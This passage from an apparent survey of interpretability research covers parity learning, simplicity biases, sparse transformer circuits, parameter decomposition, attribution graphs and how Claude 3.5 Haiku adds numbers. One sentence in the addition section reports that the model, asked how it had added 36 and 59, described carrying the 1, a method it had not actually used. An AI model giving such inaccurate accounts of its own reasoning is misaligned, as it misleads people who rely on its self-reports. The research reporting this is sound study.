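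Finding the formula by gradual improvement is much harder, because a nearly correct guess predicts the label no better than a completely wrong one. Suppose the label is the parity of bits 1, 2 and 3, and a learner guesses bits 1, 2 and 4. The guess gives the right label exactly when bits 3 and 4 are equal, which is half the time. A guess with no correct bits is also right half the time.

This leads to a lower bound that *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) uses as a benchmark for gradient descent. A gradient is an average over examples, and a learner can measure such an average only up to some error τ. The squared correlations of any bounded quantity with all the parities add up to at most 1, so it can have a correlation above τ with at most 1/τ² of them. Each measurement therefore tests at most 1/τ² candidates out of roughly n^k. To find the right parity,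 a learner that makes T measurements needs T/τ² to be at least on the order of n^k.

The bound applies to gradient descent with noisy gradients on any architecture, but not to methods that use examples individually. Each example is a linear equation modulo 2, so Gaussian elimination finds the right bits quickly if all the labels are correct.

Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of small network on parities of k bits out of n, with k = 2, 3 or 4 and n = 10, 20 or 30. They varied the batch size, the starting weights and the loss. In every combination, at least 5 of 25 runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps, given a suitable learning rate. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, so gradient descent came fairly close to the bound. On larger problems the growth became steeper.

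### Progress that the loss does not show

In most of these runs, accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then rose abruptly. Barak and colleagues found several signs that the abrupt rise did not come from a random search. A random search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but none of a million runs did. Runs with the same starting weights took similar times to succeed, even when they were trained on different examples. Widening the network stopped helping beyond a certain width, although it would speed up a random search.

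The gradient contains a faint clue from the start. Write the bits as 1 and −1, so that parity is a product, and take k = 4 with label y = x₁x₂x₃x₄. For a ReLU neuron whose weights all start at 1, the gradient for weight i is the average of

−y xᵢ × [1 if the inputs add up to 0 or more, otherwise 0]

If input i is relevant, multiplying y by xᵢ cancels xᵢ and leaves the parity of the other three relevant inputs. If input i is irrelevant, the product is the parity of five inputs. The sign of the sum correlates more strongly with parities of fewer inputs, so the relevant weights have larger gradients. With 21 inputs, the gradient sizes are 0.0046 for relevant weights and 0.0008 for the others. Measuring a difference that small takes on the order of 70,000 examples. When y is the parity of two inputs, the gradient sizes are 0.088 and 0.005, and a few hundred examples are enough.

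Training amplifies this difference long before the difference affects the network's answers. Barak and colleagues found that the largest change in any weight since the start of training grew steadily while the loss stayed flat. For an idealised network that multiplies several weighted sums together, they proved that the error rate under continuous gradient descent stays at or above 49% for nearly all the time before training succeeds. Their proof for an ordinary ReLU network requires specially chosen starting weights and batches of about n^k examples, but their experiments often succeeded with much smaller batches.

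### Staircases and leaps

A longer formula can be much easier to learn. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two functions that depend on the same four inputs out of d, again written as 1 and −1:

- staircase: z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄
- single product: z₁z₂z₃z₄

With the staircase, the first gradient already correlates clearly with z₁. Once the network has learned z₁, the term z₁z₂ has only one unknown input, so z₂ becomes easy to find, and then z₃ and z₄ in the same way. The single product has no such first step, so the network must align with all four inputs at once. At the start, the useful part of the gradient is about d^(−3/2), or 0.001 for d = 100.

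Abbe and colleagues define a function's leap by arranging its terms in the order that keeps the largest number of new inputs in any one term as small as possible. That number is the leap. They conjecture that a network needs about d^(leap − 1) training steps, and never fewer than about d. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, this gives for d = 100:

| Function | Leap | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
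| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1 | 100 |
| z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 2 | 100 |
| z₁ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 3 | 10,000 |
| z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 4 | 1,000,000 |

A method that combines fixed features, without learning new ones, needs on the order of d⁴ examples (100 million) for any of the four.

In an experiment with 100 inputs and 300 neurons, the target had four terms, made of the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs. The network learned them in that order, with a plateau in the error before each new term. The conjecture remains unproved for inputs of 1 and −1. Abbe and colleagues proved a version for normally distributed inputs and certain functions. They assumed that the two layers are trained one after the other, the size of the weights is limited, each step uses a new example, and the number of relevant inputs stays small.

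The staircase may also help explain why Liu and colleagues' transformers learned parity over 100 symbols. They were given the correct answer after every symbol, so their targets were x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃ and so on, each adding one input to the previous target.

The leap predicts roughly when a network will learn each part of a formula, and in what order, but not how the neurons will compute them. A formula's length is a poor guide to how quickly training will find it, because the shortest formula in the table takes the longest to learn.

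### A bias toward simple functions

Another way to predict what training will find is to ask which functions are common among random networks. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) describes a test of networks with 7 Boolean inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and one yes-or-no output. Some functions came up repeatedly when the weights were chosen at random, which would almost never happen if all 2¹²⁸ possible functions were equally likely. These functions all had low Lempel–Ziv complexity, meaning that their truth tables consist largely of repeated patterns. Trained networks also made more errors on new inputs when the target function was more complex.

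*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves that a single neuron with random weights and no bias term is equally likely to output 1 on each possible number of truth-table rows. With two inputs of 0 or 1, it outputs 1 on none, one, two or three of the four rows, each with probability 1/4. With 7 inputs, it has a 1 in 128 chance of outputting 0 on every row, compared with 1 in 2¹²⁸ for a randomly filled truth table. According to a review in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), the bias on Boolean functions persists, to a first approximation, across many ways of choosing the random weights.

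In transformers, the bias shows up as low sensitivity. A function's sensitivity at an input is the number of bits that would change the output if flipped alone. Parity of 20 bits has sensitivity 20 at every input. The function that checks whether at least 11 of 20 bits are on has an average sensitivity of only 3.5, because most inputs are too far from the threshold for one bit to matter. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) reports that transformers with uniformly random weights mostly compute functions of very low sensitivity, and are much more likely to do so than LSTMs, a type of recurrent network.

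*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) proves that, on long inputs, a transformer can fit a sensitive function only in a sharp minimum of the loss, where tiny changes to the weights ruin the fit. The proof makes no assumptions about precision or hard attention. This result fits the difficulty of training transformers on parity better than the circuit bounds do, since parity is in TC0.

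*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) gives a stronger result for functions that are sensitive at every input, meaning that each input has at least one bit whose flipping changes the output. For long enough inputs, random weights have probability zero of producing such a function. Rarity does not explain this, since about 37% of all Boolean functions are sensitive at every input. In a random truth table, a given input has sensitivity zero with probability 2⁻ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ inputs, so on average one has sensitivity zero, and the chance that none does is about 1/e, or 37%.

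The paper predicts that transformers effectively cannot learn FIRST, the function that returns the first bit of its input. Its logic circuit is a single wire, so having a small circuit evidently doesn't make a function simple for a transformer. The theorem covers random weights and long inputs, so a trained transformer might still learn FIRST at ordinary lengths.

These biases also apply to functions rather than mechanisms. The clock and pizza algorithms compute the same function, so we can't use a preference for simple functions to predict which one training will find.

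### Why modular addition leads to waves

The best example of deriving a learned algorithm from first principles is modular addition. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) derived the waves that Nanda and colleagues had found by reverse engineering.

For a pair of numbers a and b, the margin is the score of the right answer minus the highest score of any wrong one. A network's overall margin is its smallest margin on any pair. Scaling up the weights increases the margin without changing any answers, so a fair comparison fixes their total size. An earlier theorem shows that if the training loss includes a penalty on the size of the weights, the margin of the weights with the lowest possible loss approaches the maximum as the penalty shrinks towards zero.

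Morwani and colleagues studied a network with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input. Each neuron adds (uₐ + v_b)² w_c to the score of answer c. The argument has three steps:

1. Average the margin over all pairs and all wrong answers. No network's smallest margin can exceed this average. If û, v̂ and ŵ are the strengths of the waves that make up a neuron's weights, the neuron's contribution to the average is proportional to the sum of û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j) over all frequencies j other than zero.
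2. The limit on weight size fixes the sum of the squared strengths. Because each term multiplies three strengths, it pays to concentrate them. Splitting the weights evenly between two frequencies gives 2 × (1/2)^(3/2) = 0.71 times as much as putting everything into one. The best neurons therefore use a single frequency, with phases that make the score peak at c = a + b.
3. Combine 4(p − 1) such neurons, where p is the modulus, so that every pair has the same margin. The smallest margin then equals the average, so no network can do better.

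In every network with the maximum margin, each neuron has a single frequency, and together the neurons cover every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2. Other weights can also give all the right answers, but with a smaller margin.

Experiments agreed with this prediction about the mechanism. Morwani and colleagues trained networks of this type by gradient descent, and almost every neuron ended up with one frequency, all the frequencies appeared, and the margin approached the predicted value. With ReLU neurons and an ordinary weight penalty, a neuron's main frequency typically accounted for about 90% of the strength of its input weights.

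The derivation assumes that the neurons square their input and have no biases, and that there are at least 4(p − 1) of them. It also assumes that the training data contains every pair, so the theorem cannot explain how a network generalises from 30% of them. The penalty, which is the sum of the cubed lengths of the neurons' weight vectors, is also unusual. Most importantly, the theorem describes the best possible weights but doesn't prove that gradient descent reaches them.

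The theorem also predicts more frequencies than the transformer uses. For p = 113 it predicts 56, but the network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five. In the ideal network, the 56 cosines add up to 56 for the right answer and −0.5 for every wrong one, so no wrong answer comes close, but the transformer worked with fewer. The theorem explains why waves are a good solution, but it doesn't predict how many a transformer will use or whether it will combine them as a clock or a pizza.

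The same method gives the weights for sparse parity in a network whose neurons raise their input to the power k. The irrelevant inputs get zero weight, and in each active neuron the relevant ones get weights of equal size.

### What general theories predict

Simon and colleagues see results like these as early parts of the learning mechanics they expect. Most of what it predicts well so far concerns the training process or the overall loss:

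| Line of work | What it predicts | What it implies about mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Networks with the nonlinear functions removed | When the network learns each component of the task, strongest first | Little, because the network computes only a weighted sum |
| Very wide networks whose weights barely move | Error on new data | Little, because hidden activations stay close to their random starting values |
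| Scaling laws | Loss as a power of computing, data and network size | Nothing directly |
| Edge of stability | The sharpest curvature of the loss, which settles near 2/η for learning rate η | Nothing directly |

Even the scaling laws are largely empirical, and no theory can yet reliably derive their exponents in realistic settings. For networks that learn new nonlinear features, Simon and colleagues find separately solved cases but no common framework. They consider it almost hopeless to develop a theory that tracks individual weights in large systems.

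*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) comes closer to predicting a mechanism and the order in which its parts form. The theory describes how two-layer networks acquire features one at a time, with a plateau before each. In its modular-addition example, the modulus is 20 and the neurons square their input. The network receives each number as a shifted copy of a fixed pattern made of three waves, with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The theory predicts that the network will acquire the strongest wave first and the weakest last, but this order comes from the chosen pattern. In the usual encoding, where each number has its own input, waves of all frequencies are equally strong, so strength alone cannot predict which ones a network will pick.

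Simon and colleagues leave open whether training minimises a precise measure of complexity, such as the size of a logic circuit or of the weights, and whether the network circuits that interpretability researchers find would follow from it. Circuit size alone is unlikely to be the measure, since four-bit parity takes three gates and FIRST takes none.

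## Language models trained to have readable circuits

Theorists can't yet predict which mechanism a language model will learn, but researchers can restrict training so that the mechanism is more likely to be readable. One restriction is to replace every neuron with a logic gate. A milder one keeps ordinary neurons and attention and limits only the number of connections between them.

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero. This makes the weights hard to interpret, even for someone who knows the features. According to an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, large weights can connect features that never interact on real data, because the features share a limited set of channels (the entries in the list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each token). If each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels, the model is less able to spread one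 concept over many of them.

### Training with one weight in a thousand

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained language models to have readable circuits at OpenAI, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained GPT-2-style transformers, most with eight layers and 2,048 channels, to continue Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept fell gradually over the first half of training, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero at one step can become nonzero later, because training still computes a gradient for every weight.

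To measure how readable the models were, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each. In one, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must follow a variable's name with ".add" if the variable was defined earlier as a set, or "+=" if it was defined as a string.

For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest set of parts that could do it with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. A part is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads or writes one channel. They froze all other parts at their average activation over the training data. They gave each part an adjustable number that determined whether it stayed, and used gradient descent to reduce both the loss and the number of parts. This search does not guarantee the smallest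 possible circuit, and the researchers could still remove parts from some circuits by hand.

At any given task loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from a dense model that predicts code equally well. Gao and colleagues also ran the opposite test, removing only the circuit, and performance on the task collapsed. By these tests, the circuits were both sufficient and necessary for the task.

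Removing more weights from a model of fixed size makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improves both.

### Closing a string

The string-closing circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections, few enough to draw on one page. It works in two steps:

1. In the first feedforward layer, one neuron detects opening quotation marks of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
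2. A later attention head uses the first neuron to decide where to attend and copies the value of the second. A positive value leads to a double closing mark and a negative value to a single one.

This is nearly a logical rule: if the opening mark was double, the closing mark is double, and otherwise it is single. It isn't strictly logical because the head outputs a weighted average, so if a text contained opening marks of both kinds, the answer would depend on how much attention each received.

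The four main components of the circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, nine of which this task uses. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could have found this circuit from the weights, without knowing the task. Their account treats the head's query (the signal that determines what the head attends to) as constant. They tested this simplification on the whole training distribution, and fixing the query at a constant value in the full model raised the loss by less than a fifth as much as setting it to zero did.

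### Counting brackets

When a Python list ends, the model has to choose between "]" for a flat list and "]]" for a nested one. A logical circuit could add 1 for each opening bracket, subtract 1 for each closing bracket, and check whether the total is at least 2. The model does something cruder:

1. Several channels detect opening brackets.
2. An attention head spreads its attention evenly over the text so far, so it outputs the average of this detector.
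3. A second head compares the average with a threshold, and favours "]]" if the average is high enough.

Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A flat list with one opening bracket in 10 tokens gives an average of 0.1, and a nested list with two gives 0.2, so the model gets both right. But if the nested list grows to 20 tokens, its average falls to 0.1 and the model will probably choose "]" by mistake. In effect, the circuit is a threshold gate on the number of opening brackets, with a threshold that rises with the length of the text.

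Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and then found it in the full model, which often closed long nested lists with a single bracket. Dense models of similar capability made the same mistake. The researchers also expected, based on the circuit, that unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list would raise the average, and adding such a comment made the model output "]]".

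This is stronger evidence than the pruning results, because predictions based on the circuit were correct for the unpruned model on unfamiliar inputs. A description that used only "nested" and "not nested" would not have predicted the failure, because the failure depends on the size of a graded signal.

The circuit was also harder to isolate. Gao and colleagues reduced its diagram to 7 parts and 4 connections by removing parts that seemed redundant and rescaling others to compensate. The circuit's parts, including those left out of the diagram, have about 1,500 connections to the rest of the model, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without starting from the task.

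### The price of sparsity

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar capability. This is partly because graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match dense models in efficiency. They also had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

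The tasks are also easy. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day interpreting each by hand. In the third, which tracks the type of a variable, they could identify a two-step method but not a clean set of parts. More complicated behaviour would probably need very large circuits even if everything else went well, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that some of it may have no simple description.

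One of their experiments tested almost directly whether the circuits are logic circuits. They forced every part of a circuit to output one of only two values and measured how much worse the circuit performed. The circuits still worked on many tasks, though the results were noisy. Some parts can't be reduced to two values but are still understandable, such as a bracket channel with separate levels for outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. Allowing more nonzero weights made circuits larger but generally made their parts easier to restrict to two values, so the models with the smallest circuits were not the ones that behaved most like logic.

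### Pruning can invent a circuit

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment with two-layer models trained on children's stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits. But pruning also found a circuit for the nonsensical task of continuing a sentence with "when" if it mentions a girl and "is" if it mentions a boy. About 30 parts were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing the right pronoun.

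Even on sensible tasks, a pruned circuit could work differently from the model it came from. One attention head attended strongly to a person's name in the full model but equally to every word in the circuit. Other parts became active on different inputs. For example, one was active on male names in the full model but on female names in the circuit.

The clearest test used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun should match the gender of the first name. In the prompts used for pruning, the two names always differed in gender, so a circuit could also succeed by using the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model can't have relied on this second rule, because it was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs ended with a circuit that did rely on it and got almost all of the same-gender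 sentences wrong.

Part of the problem is a normalising step in the transformer, which rescales activations to a standard size. Removing most parts of the model makes the activations smaller, and the step then amplifies whatever remains, so a few parts can produce a confident answer they could not have produced in the full model. When Drori fixed the scale at its original values, the circuits became much larger.

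These results are evidence against the pruning method, not against sparse training. They may also overstate the problem for the OpenAI circuits, because Drori set removed parts to zero instead of their average, which gave smaller but possibly less faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits would fail a stricter test, in which removed parts take values drawn at random from real text. The bracket circuit is better supported than most, since predictions based on it held in the full model.

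### Bridges to ordinary models

A readable sparse model would be more useful if it could explain a dense model that people already use. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two with "bridges", which translate the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back before each attention and feedforward layer. They trained the sparse model and the bridges together so that the translations would be accurate and a run that started in one model and finished in the other would give the dense model's answers.

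To test the bridges, the researchers changed a channel in the sparse model that records the type of quotation mark, switching it from double to single. When they translated this change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. In a second test, they changed a channel that records whether a line of code should end in a colon, and the effect was weaker.

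The evidence so far comes from two hand-picked channels and one small, four-layer dense model. The tests show that some direction in the dense model's activations affects the answer in the expected way, but not that the model computes that direction with the same circuit.

### Explaining one weight at a time

The 20 tasks cover only a little of what a model does. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) started from single weights instead of tasks. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write short Python functions to describe those places. A function might pick out numbers between 200 and 299.

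To score a function, they removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the function returned "true". A good function recovers at least 75% of the lost performance this way, and restoring the weight everywhere else recovers at most 25%. The function also has to return "true" on no more than half of all positions. The last column of this table counts only weights whose descriptions scored reliably well on new text:

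| Model | Weights explained, same text | Weights explained, new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages exclude weights that are zero. Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the nonzero weights still have no accurate short description. Even for the weights that do, the explanation is partial, because the function describes when the weight matters but not what it does.

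Neurons in dense models may be easier to work with than weights. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits built from ordinary neurons are as sparse as those built from features learned by sparse autoencoders.

### Splitting a trained model's weights into parts

Another approach keeps the dense model and looks for simple parts inside its weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced this idea, called parameter decomposition, on toy networks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made it cheaper, and Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum of pieces:

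W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece reads one direction of the input, V, and writes to one direction of the output, U. The remainder Δ should be small and unimportant. A second network estimates how necessary each piece is at each token. Training favours decompositions that use few pieces at a time, and requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when the others are removed.

Bushnaq and colleagues require the output to stay roughly the same when any combination of the unneeded pieces is fully or partially removed. Removing them all at once would be too weak a test, because two important pieces with opposite effects can cancel out and look unneeded. The researchers test random combinations and use gradient ascent to search for the most damaging ones.

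The model uses about 10,000 pieces in total and needs an average of 205 for each token. The total hardly changed when the researchers allowed half as many pieces or four times as many, which suggests that it depends more on the model than on the settings. Pieces can also span several components of the architecture. One pair directs attention to recent tokens in several attention heads at once, so studying each head separately would reveal only fragments of that mechanism.

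The sentence "The princess lost her crown" shows how much the choice of test matters. The full model gives "her" a probability of 59%. With only six pieces active, the probability rises to 90%, and those six are easy to follow: four indicate that the princess is female, and two respond to the verb "lost". But when a search restores the most damaging combination of other pieces, the probability falls below 0.05%, because the six pieces can't suppress everything else in the model that favours other words. A circuit pruned to withstand such combinations has 150 pieces, and Bushnaq and colleagues do not try to explain all of them.

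In their similar bracket example, the model needs 158 pieces to predict the final ">" in "< u , v >". Removing the two with the strongest direct effect lowers the probability of ">" from 55% to 5%, and the model then favours other closing symbols, so these two apparently specify which kind of bracket to close. The string-closing circuit has only 12 parts, but it comes from a different kind of model and passed a weaker test.

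The decomposition does not yet accurately reproduce the original model. With only the needed pieces active, it predicts text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. Its output is fairly stable when the search for damaging combinations takes 20 steps, but becomes very unstable at 160. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the computation needed by recovering only the mechanisms that process a chosen set of data.

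Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, use a cheaper method that trains no second network. They approximate each weight matrix as a product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A, together with the matching row of B, forms a unit that reads from a few channels and writes to a few others. Finding the best such matrices is NP-hard, so the researchers use an approximate method that fits the matrices to a small sample of the model's activations. It reaches the same accuracy as competing methods with less than 1% of the data. At equal accuracy, its circuits for tasks such as choosing a pronoun typically had fewer connections than those found by competing methods, including a modified version of Bushnaq and colleagues' method.

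Yan and colleagues tested models with up to 27 billion parameters, far larger than any of OpenAI's sparse models. In the largest, however, they replaced only one matrix. They replaced all the attention and feedforward matrices only in GPT-2 Small, where the errors added up and they had to retrain the nonzero values. Their main tests also fixed removed units at their average values, so these tests don't rule out the kind of hidden cancellation that Bushnaq and colleagues' search is meant to expose.

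## What has been found inside large language models

Researchers have found mechanisms inside commonly used language models, even though nobody trained these models to be interpretable. Researchers usually pick one behaviour, trace what causes it on chosen prompts, and alter the suspected parts to see whether the behaviour changes. Many of their accounts are convincing, but each covers only a small part of what the model does.

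### From attention heads to features

The best-known early example concerns GPT-2 Small, which completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Kevin Wang and colleagues, 2022) traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others pass this information to a third group, which attends to "Mary" rather than "John" and copies that name to the output. When the researchers fixed all the other heads at average values, these 26 reproduced 87% of the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names.

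The procedure is almost a logical rule: output the name that appears and is not repeated. The heads that carry it out are more complicated than the rule. Removing the heads that copy the name caused other heads, which had done little before, to take over the job. A few heads also make the right name less likely, which one would not expect from the rule.

An attention head is a large unit that can do different jobs on different texts. Sparse autoencoders look for smaller units. They take a layer's activations x, compute a long list of features f, and rebuild the activations from it:

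f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the sum of the features, so only a few features are active at once. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied this method to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons and rewrote their activity as more than 4,000 features, including one for Arabic script and one for DNA sequences. Anthropic later found features in its model Claude. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* describes how Anthropic's researchers boosted a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, after which the model mentioned the bridge in its answers even when it was irrelevant.

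Features like these show that a direction can have a meaning, but not how much of the model the dictionary captures. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much a language model's predictions worsen when one of the best autoencoders of the time is inserted into it. The predictions usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. This estimate was for one autoencoder at one layer, and tracing a circuit takes several autoencoders. Most papers made the damage look small by reporting the loss on a linear scale, where a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. The first rise is much worse, because reducing the loss from 2.0 to 1.5 takes far more training than reducing it from 5.0 to 4.5.

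Enthusiasm had faded by 2025. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an overview of the field, reports that different teams got different dictionaries from the same model, and that a feature labelled "God" might turn on for any awe-inspiring text, or for text with no visible connection to religion. Autoencoders also find features that look interpretable in networks with random weights, so a feature with a sensible label may not reflect a learned mechanism.

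### How to build an attribution graph

Features are more informative if one can see how they affect each other. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced a method that draws this as a graph, one prompt at a time. It uses a relative of the autoencoder called a transcoder, which learns to imitate what a feedforward layer does instead of rebuilding its activations. In their version, a feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. The method then works as follows:

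1. Replace every feedforward layer with the transcoder's features. The result is the replacement model.
2. Run the original model on the prompt, and fix the attention patterns and normalising factors at the values they took there.
3. At every layer and token, add back whatever the transcoder got wrong. These corrections are the error nodes, and with them the replacement gives exactly the original output on this prompt.
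4. Calculate the direct effect of each node on each later one. With attention and normalisation fixed, a feature's input is just a weighted sum of earlier features, input tokens and errors, so the effect is the earlier node's activation times a fixed weight.
5. Delete the nodes and connections that contribute little to the output, and group similar features by hand.

For example, if a "Texas" feature has activation 2 and the weight from it to a feature that promotes the word "Austin" is 0.3, it adds 0.6 to that feature's input. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a connection like this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with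 California features, the model answered "Sacramento". But the graph also had a connection directly from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step inference is only part of how the model gets the answer.

The same work found that the model planned rhymes when writing poetry. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for the rhyme "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line. The researchers had expected it to choose a rhyme only at the end of that line.

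The method has two large gaps. An error node affects later nodes but has no inputs, so any trace that reaches one stops there. And because the method takes attention patterns as given, it cannot explain why a head attended to one word and not another. That selection is nearly the whole mechanism in the Mary and John task, where the model gets the answer right by attending to the right name. Anthropic researchers have since extended the graphs to cover attention.

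The error nodes also make the replacement model look better than it is. Without them, the largest replacement for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these accounts capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

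### Adding 36 and 59

These graphs show that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers using two groups of features, rather than the school method of adding the ones, carrying, and then adding the tens. For 36 + 59, one group responds to the rough size of the two numbers and leads to features for a sum of around 92. The other responds to their last digits, and includes a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" that favours answers ending in 5. Together, the two groups produce 95.

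The rough estimate doesn't have to be very accurate. If it places the sum between 88 and 97, the only number in that range that ends in 5 is 95. The model doesn't need a separate step to carry the 1, because the estimate already includes it. If the estimate were further off, we would expect the model to get the last digit right and the tens digit wrong.

The last-digit feature is also useful outside arithmetic exercises. It was active in a list of scientific references when the model had to predict the year of a journal's 36th volume. Volume 0 would have appeared in 1959, so the model had to add 36 and 59. When the researchers asked the model how it had added these numbers in an arithmetic exercise, it described carrying the 1, which was not the method it had used. It had presumably learned that explanation from human-written text, and nothing forced the explanation to match the mechanism.

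Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a similar arrangement in several open models by examining individual neurons. The important neurons each follow a simple heuristic. One might be active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raise the scores of all the answers in that range. Others respond to one number's size, or to its remainder after division by some small number. No single heuristic gives the answer, but many of them raise the right answer's score. This unordered combination explained most of the models' accuracy and was already its main source early in training.

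A third account is geometric. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that three mid-sized models place numbers on a helix whose turns repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, and add them using a version of the clock method that small transformers learn for modular addition. The accounts may be more alike than they sound, because a wave that repeats every 10 numbers tracks the last digit, and one that repeats every 100 gives the rough size of a two-digit number. A neuron that follows one of these waves will therefore look like a heuristic when its activity is plotted.

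Each heuristic is easy to read as logic, since "the result is between 150 and 180" is either true or false. The model combines the heuristics by a weighted vote, as a threshold gate does. Nobody has found a procedure for addition in these models that fits in a few lines and works for numbers of any length, and the models probably don't contain one. An accurate description would therefore be a long list of heuristics and their weights, like the 300-line sorting program that Friedman and colleagues extracted from a small transformer.

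### Writing a circuit as a rule

Papers usually describe a circuit in a diagram and a few paragraphs of prose, which leaves room for interpretation. In 2026 Aljaafari and colleagues attempted to state discovered circuits as logical rules. Anybody can apply such a rule to a new prompt and check whether it gives the model's answer.

The two examples above show what can get lost. For the Mary and John task, the rule would be

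answer(x) = occurs(x) AND NOT occurs_twice(x)

When there are three names and one is repeated, the rule allows two answers. The model still scores one of them higher, and the rule doesn't determine which. For addition, the rule would combine "the sum is between 88 and 97" with "the sum ends in 5". But the features for rough size fade gradually around 88 and 97, so someone has to choose a cutoff for when the first condition counts as true.

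Such graded signals can predict a model's mistakes, as they did in the bracket-counting circuit. So a rule extracted from a circuit should have to predict the model's errors as well as its successes.

### Concepts the model can report

Another 2026 result comes closer to measuring how much of a model's computation passes through readable concepts. *No Space Like J-Space* summarises an Anthropic paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, that uses a technique called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the lens calculates how a small change in the model's internal state affects the words it later produces, averaged over many contexts. This gives a direction for each word, and the "J-space" is the set of states formed by combining a few of these directions.

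The J-space contains intermediate steps in reasoning. In a question about how many legs a spider has, "spider" leads to "legs" and then to "eight". Replacing "France" with "China" in the J-space changes the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency to match. This is strong evidence that several later computations use the same representation.

The J-space typically holds about 25 concepts at a time, many of which overlap. When the researchers removed the whole space, the model lost abilities such as translation, which depend on abstract intermediate steps, but it remained coherent and kept most of its capabilities. Nothing appears in the J-space during sufficiently automatic tasks. This readable part of the model is therefore important for some of the behaviour people most want to understand, but much of the rest depends on other parts of the model.

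### The cat-and-car neuron

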